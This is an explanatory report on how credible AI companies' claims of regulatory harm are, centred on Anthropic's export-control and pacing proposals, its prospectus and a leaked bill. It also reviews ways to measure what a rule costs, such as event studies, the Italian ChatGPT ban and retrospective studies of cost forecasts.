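Anthropic is the obvious company to test these theories on because it has asked for more rules than its main rivals. It has supported tighter export controls since at least March 2025. In a later post, it described two scenarios for 2028. In the one it prefers, the United States has tightened the controls further and disrupted Chinese developers' distillation of American models. In the other, the gaps remain open and Chinese companies catch up.

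Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security policy, wrote in testimony to the Senate's foreign relations committee that China invests heavily in energy, talent and compute but "meaningfully lags only on compute". If that is correct, chip controls affect the one important resource in which Chinese developers are weak. They raise the costs of Anthropic's Chinese competitors and leave its own almost unchanged, since it buys chips and does not sell them. Nvidia loses the sales. A company that only wanted to hold back its rivals would therefore ask for these controls.

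A company that sincerely feared a Chinese lead would ask for the same rules as one seeking a commercial advantage, so the request alone cannot distinguish between the two motives. What Anthropic has given up is more informative. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei listed nine decisions in October 2026 that he said had cost the company commercially, including turning away companies under Chinese control. In a February 2026 statement, Amodei had put the revenue lost by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party at several hundred million dollars. That is a large sum, although the figure comes from the company. Turning these firms away also benefits Anthropic commercially, because it makes its models harder for Chinese developers to distil.

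### The dispute over Amodei's essay

In September 2026, Amodei extended his requests to the speed of AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he wrote that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that safety work needed time to keep up. He proposed that frontier developers give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that their governments seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access. On China, he also wanted restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation, according to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* (The Indian Express).

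China Daily, a Chinese state newspaper, called the push for an AI slowdown "self-serving" in an editorial on 14 September. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had backed the proposal. The newspaper described the three men's statements as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. It compared the plan to a club that drafts its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes another state newspaper, the Global Times, as writing of "regulatory monopolies".

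American critics also asked who would benefit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can make AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race that its chief executive wanted to slow. The company had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to go public. President Trump called the fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. A columnist in The New Indian Express replied in *Who gets to set AI's speed?* with Stigler's argument that industries seek regulation because it benefits them. The columnist also pointed out that Amodei wanted the United States both to slow down and to widen its lead over China.

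Amodei's own text partly supports the critics. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". If every company slows down equally, the leader keeps its lead. The companies would also need an antitrust exemption to agree on limits, because the law normally treats an agreement between competitors to restrict what they develop as collusion.

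The accusation fits some of his proposals better than others, because different companies would pay for them.

| Proposal | Who would bear the cost | What Anthropic has done without a law |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators in every frontier developer | All frontier developers, including Anthropic | Let evaluators in, with limits on what they see |
| Limits on the pace of progress | All frontier developers in the countries that agree | Delayed one training run and adopted a 14-day wait |
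| Tighter chip controls and action on distillation | Chinese developers and American chip makers | Turned away customers under Chinese control |

Only the chip controls and the measures on distillation burden Anthropic's rivals but not Anthropic. The limits on pace would burden a leader more than its followers in one respect. Anthropic estimates that its model Claude leads 26% of its AI research and development, so a rule restricting the use of new models for such research would deprive the company of substantial help.

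#### What Anthropic has given up

In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) answered the charge of self-interest by pointing to Anthropic's record. He wrote that the company had "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points. His main earlier example was Mythos. Constantin reports that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards. Amodei thought Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting.

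The new example was a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model acquires its general abilities. Amodei called this very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) adds that dozens of engineers have moved from capabilities to safety, security and compliance, and that more than 100 other employees are following. Smaller-scale research continues and will make up for part of the delay.

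These acts would be good costly signals if outsiders could confirm them. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the software blog Tech Trenches, argues that they cannot, because Anthropic set the original date for the training run, chose the new one, and decides when its security is good enough to begin. It accepts that the company delayed something, because Anthropic had mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. It also points out that Anthropic kept releasing products, including Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after the September essay.

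A second weakness is that some of these steps would make sense for a company that cared only about money. Amodei gave protecting the model weights (the trained parameters) as one of the two main reasons for the delay. A thief who copied the weights would have Anthropic's most valuable product, so any owner would want to protect them. If a purely commercial company would have been half as likely to delay as a sincere one, the delay should double the odds that Anthropic is sincere, which is far less than the factor of 12 in the example of the costly step.

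Outside evaluators could settle some of these doubts, and how much access they get is a test of the commitment. The evaluation organisation METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The blogger thezvi supports much of what Amodei proposes, but writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the developers have let evaluators in without giving them the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

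#### The leaked bill

The most awkward evidence for Anthropic is a draft bill that it reportedly promoted in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, Politico reported on the bill in October, and the 37-page text leaked three days later. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a court to halt a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Critics said this would displace parts of SB 53, a California safety law that Anthropic had endorsed in 2025.

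Two days after the first report, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the language on pre-emption. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further in most areas. He also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for frontier developers and a government agency with the power to block dangerous models. Tech Trenches argues that a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford such requirements more easily than one trying to catch up.

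That objection applies to developers close to the frontier. The proposal exempts developers far behind it, so an ordinary start-up would be unaffected unless the threshold stayed fixed while models improved, as Ball fears. The leaked draft gives a different and stronger reason for suspicion than the essay does. Its narrow powers to halt a model and its limits on state law would have done more to protect Anthropic from regulation than to burden rivals.

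### Have AI companies asked for barriers to entry?

Some defenders of the industry reply that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules that keep competitors out. On safety rules for AI, the record largely supports them. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, compiled the lobbying positions of seven developers up to 2025:

- Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI tried to weaken the obligations that the EU's AI Act would place on general-purpose models.
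- Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill of 2024. Musk supported it. Anthropic first obtained changes that softened it and then wrote that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs".
- Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI supported the pre-emption of state laws in 2025, and Anthropic opposed it.

If the largest developers had seen safety rules as a useful obstacle for smaller ones, they would probably have welcomed at least some of those rules. OpenAI's record is especially hard to reconcile with a plan to raise rivals' costs. Altman told Congress in May 2023 that regulation was essential and suggested licences for powerful models, which critics saw as an attempt to shut out competitors. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, notes that within fifteen months he was lobbying against what it calls a minor safety provision.

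The evidence has limits. SB 1047 covered only a narrow class of advanced models made by the largest companies, which would have opposed a rule aimed at themselves even if they favoured rules aimed at others. The positions are also mostly public, and the leaked Anthropic draft shows that private requests can differ. Stigler's theory does not require a barrier to entry either. A weak federal law that replaces stricter state laws can benefit large and small companies alike.

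Chip controls are the clearest exception, because they keep competitors from getting chips they need. But the companies that would gain from these controls disagreed over the diffusion rule.

### The money at stake

Companies also spend money to influence these disputes. In their federal disclosures for 2025, Meta reported spending about $26 million on lobbying, and OpenAI and Anthropic reported about $3 million each. These totals cover every subject a company lobbied on, so only part of Meta's spending concerned AI.

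Election spending is larger. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that favours light regulation and national rules in place of state ones, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group said in January 2026 that it had raised $125 million in 2025. Meta set up its own committees with tens of millions of dollars. On the other side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. Anthropic said the policies it hoped to advance included export controls on chips.

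The amounts spent show that the companies care about the rules, but are poor evidence of serious harm. Anthropic's $20 million is about 0.025 per cent of what it raised in its share sale. A large developer could rationally spend more than $100 million to stop a law from delaying one important product by a few weeks, or to avoid liability for accidents, even if it were not losing ground to a rival.

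Some companies that warn the government about China also sell to it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology firms promoted the idea of a race. It notes that the data company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion and that Scale AI received a $249 million defence deal in 2022. For these firms, the warning can bring in revenue even if it does not affect regulation.

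### Why a motive does not make a claim false

A company may make a claim because it benefits from being believed, but the claim can still be true. In the example of the official, companies complained about 80% of harmless rules because complaining benefited them. The complaint therefore had almost no value as evidence, and her estimate rose only from 20% to 23%. If companies complained about every rule, harmful or not, the estimate would stay at exactly 20%. It would fall below that only if companies complained less often about harmful rules than about harmless ones, which would be strange. Concluding that a rule must be harmless because Nvidia or Meta opposes it is as large an error as simply believing them.

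The same holds for those who ask for rules. Yandle's bootleggers profited from the Sunday closing laws, but their profits had no bearing on whether Sunday drinking did harm. The people who accuse Amodei of self-interest have interests too. China Daily belongs to a state that would gain from weaker chip controls, and investors in smaller AI companies would gain if there were no testing rules.

Agreement is stronger evidence when it comes from someone with a different interest. On the day of the China Daily editorial, a Chinese government standards body published an updated AI safety framework. It described a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement", the development that had alarmed Amodei, and called for vigilance in case the technology moved faster than people could control. The standards body had nothing to gain from Anthropic's share sale, so its agreement supports his account of the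 danger, but not his view that China should have fewer chips.

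## Evidence that can separate real damage from claimed damage

A company that exaggerates may still have suffered a real loss, so officials need evidence that would look different if the loss were imaginary. Such evidence is stronger when the company would struggle to produce it without having been harmed, and when it shows what would have happened without the rule. Letters and testimony are weakest on both counts. Commissioned studies, statements to investors, the company's conduct, share prices and natural experiments are usually better, listed roughly from weakest to strongest. Audited internal records are the best evidence of what a rule cost, but officials still need a comparison to work out what the company would have done without the rule.

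### Letters, testimony and commissioned studies

Letters and testimony mainly help officials learn how a company expects a rule to harm it. On 7 February 2024, a witness told Canadian legislators that an AI bill covered even lower-risk technology and "could dampen innovation", according to openparliament.ca (2024), a website that republishes parliamentary proceedings. The witness expected smaller businesses to hesitate to adopt AI because they would doubt they could comply. This is plausible, but the statement doesn't include how large the harm would be or when it would occur. A witness who knowingly lies to a legislature may face penalties, but nobody can disprove a claim that a bill "could" dampen innovation. Legislators can best respond by asking which businesses have delayed which projects.

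A commissioned study gives a dollar estimate, but the estimate depends heavily on assumptions that the summary may not mention. Suppose a trade association pays for a study of state AI laws. The consultants assume that each law applies to 10,000 firms and that each firm spends 500 hours complying, at $100 an hour. That comes to $500 million per law. They multiply by 50 states and announce a cost of $25 billion.

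A critic accepts the 500 hours per firm and the $100 an hour but changes three other assumptions. The law binds only the 1,000 firms that build the systems it covers, so one state's law costs $50 million. Those firms would do half the work anyway, which leaves $25 million. They can also reuse most of their documents, so each of the other 49 states adds only a tenth of the first state's cost. The total is now $147.5 million, less than 1% of the original figure.

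The funder also decides whether to publish. An association that pays for three studies can release only the one with the highest total, so readers never hear of the others. A study is more credible if the consultants published their method before they had results, or if they show how the total changes with each assumption.

Policy institutes' arguments can also depend on a single assumption. ITIF, a technology policy institute in Washington, argues that Western AI firms "divert engineering talent and capital into compliance" while their Chinese competitors face no comparable burden at home. The conclusion that Western rules help China depends on that claim about Chinese firms, but China has binding AI rules, as Sheehan pointed out in the dispute over Trump's testing order.

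### What companies tell investors

A company that wants to sell shares has a reason to sound confident, but in the United States investors can sue if its registration statement, which contains the prospectus, is materially false or incomplete. Staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) review drafts of the statement. They may ask the company to substantiate a claim or say more about a risk, as National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) explains.

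The liability also leads companies to list nearly every danger, because leaving one out is legally riskier than including one that never materialises. Anthropic's risk factors fill 93 of the 335 pages in its filing, against 38 of more than 250 for Musk's company SpaceX, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies commonly disclose a sprawling set of risks when they go public. A warning that a law "could" hurt the business is therefore only slightly better evidence than a letter to a legislator. Statements about what has already happened are better evidence, and so are the company's financial accounts.

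#### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is dated 26 October. The company amended it on 2 November and listed its shares on 19 November. Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* that OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the SEC in June. OpenAI plans to wait until 2027 to list, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The public therefore cannot yet compare OpenAI's statements to governments with a prospectus.

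Anthropic warns investors that stricter rules in the United States and other Western countries may let competitors in less regulated regions innovate and grow faster, according to *The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026), a newsletter's summary of the filing. OpenAI made much the same argument to the White House in 2025. Anthropic also warns that others could use distillation to launch competing products at lower cost. Like typical risk factors, both of Anthropic's warnings describe something that may happen.

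The prospectus also describes a rule that did stop sales. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted worldwide exports of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic suspended all customers' access to the models and restored it after the department lifted the restrictions. The cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) at the time that such orders have a "chilling effect" on research. He thought OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions in revenue, and that foreign customers might switch to suppliers in their own countries.

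Anthropic's accounts allow a rough check on the damage to the company. Its revenue rose 47%, from $11.56 billion in the second quarter to $16.96 billion in the third, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). Growth in the previous quarter was 145%. The slowdown came after the order, but thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* mentions other causes, including problems with data retention in Fable, several models that users disliked, and the quality of OpenAI's Astra. The principle of non-attribution therefore rules out blaming the whole slowdown on the order. Growth of 47% does not show that the order was harmless either, since revenue might have grown faster without it.

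Companies often claim that delays harm them, and Anthropic's revenue figures support this. More than 80% of its revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. A rule that delayed each new model by two months could therefore affect a large part of a frontier developer's sales, especially if it did not delay rivals' models too.

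#### One company, two audiences

An official comparing what a company tells legislators with what it tells investors should look for statements about the same rule from about the same time. Suppose a company tells a legislature that a bill will force it out of the state, and a month later tells investors that it expects no material effect from new laws. If the state provides 1% of its sales, both statements can be true, because losing 1% may not matter to the company's value. If the state provides 20%, at least one of them is wrong. Nvidia's filings allow this comparison for export controls because they give dollar amounts for lost sales.

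Successive drafts can also help. National Law Review compares a company's first confidential draft with its public prospectus, because SEC staff may have questioned a risk factor that changed. Some changes have other causes, such as new events or a management decision.

Anthropic is unusual because it asks governments for rules. In a statement supporting the diffusion rule, it argued that without strong export controls, the infrastructure for training frontier models could move overseas. The table compares this and two other public positions with the prospectus, as CTB with Zhou Zhou and TechCentral.ie report it. The promise in the last row comes from Amodei's message on the day of the listing, which appears in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

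| Subject | To governments and the public | To investors |
|---|---|---|
| Safety rules | Frontier developers should wait 60 to 90 days before release, and an agency should be able to block dangerous models | Stricter Western rules may help less regulated competitors |
| Chip controls | Strong controls protect the American lead | Controls have already affected the supply of chips, and changes could alter the price of compute |
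| The company's own caution | "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" | Its safety measures may slow its progress compared with rivals that take fewer precautions |

A company that opposes a rule will usually sound alarmed in front of legislators and calm in front of investors. Anthropic does the opposite, partly because the law requires it to warn investors. The first two rows don't conflict, because a company can want a rule and still expect it to cost money. The third row is harder to reconcile with the rest of the filing. Amodei promised unconditionally to take as long as safety requires, but thezvi reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will slow development only if the whole industry does. The prospectus deserves more weight than the promise because investors can sue over it, although Anthropic had by then delayed one training run on its own.

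#### Zhipu and MiniMax

Chinese developers that sell shares have a reason to play down the harm from American restrictions. The United States put Zhipu, a Beijing developer of open-weight models, on its Entity List in January 2025, so suppliers need a licence to sell it American technology. Zhipu replied that this would have no substantial effect on its business. A year later it listed its shares in Hong Kong, one day before its competitor MiniMax, which was not on the Entity List.

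Zhipu's reassurance is weak evidence that the restriction failed, because investors would pay less for a company short of chips. Its revenue more than doubled in the first half of 2025 from a year earlier, but revenue mostly reflects demand for models it had already trained. An official could learn more by using the two companies' prospectuses to compare what each spent on compute before and after January 2025. That comparison would show only the effect of the Entity List, because the general controls on advanced chips apply to both companies.

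### Conduct

A company's conduct can support or undermine its claims of harm. In May 2023, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's AI Act but would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not. Two days later he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. OpenAI has stayed, which suggests that it expects the Act to cost it less than the European market is worth, though that cost could still be large.

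Investment can be informative in the same way. Financial Express reports that by 30 September 2026, Anthropic had committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. A company that expected safety rules to stop its growth would be unlikely to sign such contracts. But it might still sign them if it expected moderate harm, because a developer cannot compete without compute.

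Companies also change their plans for reasons unrelated to a rule. A developer that closes an office two months after the state passes an AI law may be responding to the law, or to high rents or a failed product. An official can ask when the company first discussed the closure, and whether it also closed offices in states without such a law. Reassigning staff to compliance is easier to fake than closing an office, because a company can change engineers' titles without changing their work.

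### Share prices after news of a rule

An event study measures how far a share price moves, beyond what the general market explains, when news of a rule arrives. Economists first use past data to estimate the share's usual daily return and its sensitivity to the market. They then calculate the abnormal return for the day of the news:

**Abnormal return = actual return − (usual daily return + sensitivity × market return)**

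Suppose a share usually gains 0.1% a day and moves 1.2 times as much as the market. On the day a legislature unexpectedly passes an AI law, the market falls by 1%, so economists expect the share to fall by 1.1%. The share actually falls by 4.1%, so the abnormal return is −3%. If the company was worth $100 billion, investors have cut their estimate of its value by $3 billion.

Share prices are useful evidence because investors lose money if they misjudge the effect, while lobbyists do not. But prices also move for no visible reason. If a share's abnormal return typically varies by about 2 percentage points from day to day, it will move by 3% or more in either direction on roughly 13% of ordinary days. Economists therefore average over many companies or many events. When the companies are in one industry, the average is less reliable than it seems, because other news moves their shares together.

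Investors may also have expected the law. If they thought it 70% likely before the vote, the share price already reflected 70% of the loss, and the drop on the day reflects only the remaining 30%. A fall of 3% would then imply a total effect of 10%.

To find competitive harm, economists have to look at rivals' share prices as well. In the earlier two-firm model, a rule that added $3 per unit to both firms' costs reduced each one's profit by about 7%. When the rule applied to only one firm, that firm's profit fell by 13% and its rival's rose by 7%. If the share prices of all AI developers fall on news of a safety law, investors expect the law to be costly but not to put any of them at a disadvantage. If American developers' share prices fall and Chinese developers' rise, investors expect the law to help the Chinese developers.

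Until recently, economists could hardly use share prices to test whether a rule had harmed AI companies. OpenAI has no listed shares, and Google and Meta earn so much from advertising that a law on AI models barely affects their share prices. Zhipu and MiniMax have traded in Hong Kong since January 2026 and Anthropic in New York since November, so economists will be able to compare directly how their share prices react to the next unexpected rule.

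Event studies of AI mostly cover companies that use it. Pietrzak's *A trillion dollars race* measured abnormal returns for companies that mentioned ChatGPT in their SEC filings between January and May 2023. Information technology companies consistently gained, while financial and energy companies faced higher risks. But companies choose when to mention ChatGPT, and the same filing may contain other news that moves the share price.

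### Comparing affected and unaffected firms

Economists can also follow what firms do after a rule takes effect. They compare the change in the firms that the rule binds with the change in similar firms that it does not, a method called difference-in-differences:

**Effect = (affected firms after − affected firms before) − (unaffected firms after − unaffected firms before)**

Suppose a new law binds some AI developers but not others. Before the law, the bound developers took an average of 40 days to release a model after training, and the others took 38. Afterwards, the averages were 55 and 45 days. The bound developers' average rose by 15 days, but the others' rose by 7 even though the law didn't apply to them, perhaps because models had become harder to test. Subtracting 7 from 15 gives an estimated effect of 8 days, while a company that looked only at its own records would report 15.

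This estimate is valid only if both groups' release times would have changed equally without the law. Nobody can observe that directly, but it is more plausible if the two groups' release times moved together for several years before the law. It is least plausible when the law applies only to the largest developers, because they differ from the rest in many other ways.

The comparison can also overstate a firm's lost sales if the other firm is a rival that gains from the rule. When the rule in the two-firm model bound only one firm, that firm's sales fell from 30 units to 28, and its rival's rose from 30 to 31. The formula gives an effect of −3 units, which correctly measures how far the bound firm fell behind its rival but overstates its loss of 2 units by half. Economists can avoid this by choosing unaffected firms that do not compete with the affected ones, such as firms in a distant market.

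### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

A natural experiment is an event that changes conditions for some firms and not for others, ideally for reasons unrelated to how well the firms are doing. The closest example in AI regulation began on 31 March 2023, when Italy's data protection authority found that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy and restored it four weeks later, after making changes the authority wanted. Other European countries kept access throughout.

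#### Programmers' output

In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries who used GitHub, a site for storing and publishing code. The two groups' output was very similar on the working days before Italy banned ChatGPT. Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the ban, then recovered. Use of tools for getting around internet blocks also rose, which probably explains part of the recovery. Kreitmeir and Raschky also looked at GitHub activities for which ChatGPT is of no use, such as adding a member to a project, where they expected no systematic effect.

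Italian developers said at the time that losing access to AI was harmful, and some feared a severe threat to their competitiveness. The economists' first results seemed to be strong evidence of harm, but the later version of their study found mixed effects. In *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky used daily data on more than 36,000 users. Less experienced programmers in Italy produced more and better code for a short time after the ban, while experienced programmers became less productive on routine tasks. Kreitmeir and Raschky also note that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that ran on OpenAI's technology, remained available, so they measured the loss of one product, not the loss of AI assistance in general.

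*Beyond Code* (2025), a later study, compares the weekly activity of about 88,000 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal before, during and after the same ban. It found that access to ChatGPT raised productivity by 6.4%, mostly among novices, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky had found that novices briefly did better without it. The two studies used different measures of output, comparison countries and periods. An official who cites only the 50% fall, which lasted two days, is therefore choosing the most dramatic of several results.

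#### Share prices and analysts

*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that shares of Italian companies with greater exposure to generative AI underperformed those of less exposed ones by around 9% during the ban. A version dated three days later also reported that smaller companies suffered more. A summary of the same title by the investment firm Mirova gives the estimate as 8.7% and describes the method as difference-in-differences with matched European companies.

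The effect seems too large for a four-week ban. If investors value a company at 15 times its annual profit, one month's profit is less than 0.6% of its value. Even a company that earned nothing in April 2023 should have lost far less than 9%. Investors may have feared that the ban would last for years or that stricter rules would follow. Or something else may have hurt the exposed companies that month, which is not easy to rule out in a study of one event in one country.

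Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2025) focus on financial analysts in *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, the version published in an accounting journal. Using software that detects AI-written text, they found that analysts in Italy used AI less during the ban. These analysts also issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who covered the same companies. This comparison is more convincing than the share-price comparison because anything else that happened to an Italian company affected both groups of analysts.

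Bertomeu concluded from the first results that regulators should always weigh costs against benefits, and he criticised the Italian authority for acting without consulting anyone (Savat, 2023, *A cautionary tale*). But his data cover only the costs, because share prices and forecasts reflect almost none of the value of the privacy that the authority was trying to protect.

#### From users to developers

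All of these studies measure harm to people and companies that use AI, but the current complaints come mainly from those who develop it. To measure the competitive harm to OpenAI, researchers would have to follow its Italian subscribers and count how many switched to another chatbot and never returned. A ban is also far more severe than a requirement to test a model or report an incident, and researchers cannot estimate the effects of such requirements by scaling down the effect of a ban.

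Later work on interruptions to ChatGPT also concerns users. Cheng, Lin and Zhao found that trading volumes in American shares fell during ChatGPT outages, according to their university, SMU in Singapore. Outages happen repeatedly and for technical reasons, so coincidences are less likely to distort the results than with a single ban. For developers, the nearest equivalent to the Italian ban is the order of June 2026, which stopped the sale of two Anthropic models but did not cover OpenAI's. Researchers could use both companies' weekly sales from the months before and after the order to measure how many customers switched and how many came back.

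### Audited internal records

Only the companies have such figures, and an official who obtains them needs someone independent to check them. American trade law provides a model. In dumping cases, the International Trade Commission sends detailed questionnaires to producers, importers and buyers, who must certify that their answers are accurate. If a producer says it lost a sale to a cheap import, the Commission can ask the buyer. Lawyers for the other side may examine confidential answers under a protective order, so they can challenge the figures without passing them on to their clients.

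A legislature could have an auditor do the same for a claim about AI. A developer that blames a Chinese model for lost business would name the customers, and the auditor would ask them what they bought and why. For a claim about a safety rule, the auditor would examine invoices, timesheets and launch schedules. Retrospective studies of regulations use similar records to compare predicted costs with actual ones.

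Genuine records can still mislead if the company counts work it would have done anyway as compliance. The auditor should therefore check whether that work appears in budgets and plans from before anyone proposed the rule.

Suppose a developer finished training a model on 1 March and released it on 10 April, and its records show that an audit required by law ended on 9 April. The developer says the law delayed the release by 40 days. But its own safety tests ran until 31 March, and the data centre had no spare capacity to serve the model until 5 April. Without the law, it could have released the model on 5 April at the earliest, so the law delayed the release by at most five days.

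## How earlier industry predictions of harm turned out

Economists can measure what a rule cost only after companies have complied with it. They have done this for several dozen older rules, mostly American ones on pollution and workplace safety, and compared the results with earlier forecasts. Most of these studies test forecasts by government agencies, and only a few test forecasts by the regulated industries. People who say that forecasts exaggerate the cost of regulation do not always distinguish between the two kinds of forecast.

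### Forecasts by government agencies

Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared forecast and actual costs for 25 rules, ranging from the removal of lead from American petrol to a congestion charge in Singapore. They tested only the agencies' forecasts, because they expected industry's to be biased. They counted a forecast as accurate if the actual cost was within 25% of it or within its stated margin of error.

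| What the agency forecast | Too high | Accurate | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 12 | 5 | 2 | 6 |
| Cost per unit, such as a ton of pollution or a vehicle | 12 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Reduction in pollution or other harm | 9 | 10 | 4 | 2 |

The agencies overestimated the total cost of 48% of the rules and underestimated it for 8%. (The six underestimates in the paper's abstract are for cost per unit.) In 2000, Harrington and colleagues published a journal version that covers 28 rules, with a similar result.

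The two main federal agencies showed no clear bias in their forecasts of unit costs. The Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) estimates were too high for three rules and too low for four, and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's (OSHA) were too high for three and too low for two. The agencies overestimated total costs largely because the rules reduced pollution or workplace exposure less than expected. Harrington and colleagues note that in such cases society gets smaller benefits as well as lower costs.

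Simpson, then an economist at the EPA, reviewed ten surveys of this kind in *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (2011). Every survey found more overestimates than underestimates, but the margin varied. In a 2005 survey by the White House's budget office, agencies' cost forecasts were too high for 16 of 40 rules, too low for 12 and about right for 12.

A later review, Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton's *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (2021), examined 28 peer-reviewed studies of 13 EPA rules and came to no general conclusion. For 10 of the rules, companies had complied by different methods from those the EPA expected. Few of the studies had enough data to estimate a rule's total cost, so Fraas and colleagues could judge the EPA's estimates of total cost for only three rules, and only from partial data. The EPA had probably overestimated the cost of two and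 was about right on the third. It had also probably overestimated the unit cost of four rules and underestimated that of two. The 13 rules are not typical, because researchers study the industries that publish the most data. Eleven of the 28 studies concern a single programme for power plants.

### Forecasts by industry

The best-known study of industry's forecasts is by Goodstein and Hodges (1997), in *Behind the Numbers*, and covers a dozen environmental and workplace safety rules. According to Simpson, every cost forecast was higher than the later cost, and 11 of the 12 were more than twice as high. Their article for The American Prospect gives the example of CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer and were once common in car air conditioners. In 1993 carmakers estimated that limits on CFCs would add $650 to $1,200 to the price of a new car. By 1997 the estimated actual cost was $40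 to $400.

Simpson describes the study as a test of industry's forecasts, but some of the figures came from elsewhere. An OSHA contractor, for example, made the forecast for coke ovens, which turn coal into fuel for steelmaking. Harrington and colleagues object that Goodstein and Hodges sometimes compared a forecast with a later forecast instead of an actual cost. Goodstein and Hodges also found that academic and government economists generally overestimated costs by more than 100%, so a motive to exaggerate cannot fully explain the overestimates.

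A better test is to compare industry's forecast with the regulator's for the same rule, because any surprise that later reduced the cost would affect both forecasts. When California required cleaner cars in the 1990s, an industry estimate put the extra cost at $788 per car, while the state's air regulator predicted $114. In 1998, the regulator's survey found an actual cost of $83. Industry's forecast was more than nine times that figure, and the regulator's was about 1.4 times. However, the $83 figure comes from the regulator itself, and Harrington and colleagues note that studies of this rule differed mainly in how they treated indirect costs, so the gap may not be due to exaggeration alone.

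Studies of several rules at once also find that industry overestimates more than regulators do, but usually by less than in California. In 1980, the consulting firm Putnam, Hayes and Bartlett compared forecasts of capital spending under five rules with actual spending. Industry's forecasts were too high for four rules and the EPA's for three, and industry's overestimates were somewhat larger. Anderson and Sherwood (2002) found that for EPA rules on fuel and vehicles, the agency's forecasts were closer than industry's to the later price changes.

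### Why the forecasts were too high

Companies often found cheaper ways to comply than anyone had predicted. In 1974 OSHA limited workers' exposure to vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic. The most credible forecast of the cost was $1 billion, but companies spent about a quarter of that. Within a year of the rule, the industry had a new process that reduced exposure and improved production.

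A company can miss such savings without being dishonest. Before a rule is final, the company has little reason to pay engineers to find the cheapest way to comply, so it quotes the price of equipment already on sale. People also adapt once the rule is in place. When American officials considered a strict limit on a toxic chemical in cattle, they expected that farmers would have to destroy at least 17,000 animals, but the farmers took precautions and had to destroy only three.

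Delaying a rule can make an honest forecast of its harm look exaggerated. If an industry's protests postpone a rule by two years, companies have two more years to develop cheaper ways to comply. The forecast may have been nearly right for a rule that took effect immediately.

Forecasters can also expect too much of innovation. The EPA assumed that producers would soon make large amounts of cheap ethanol from grasses and farm waste. They did not, and Fraas and colleagues conclude that the agency probably underestimated the cost of its renewable fuel rule.

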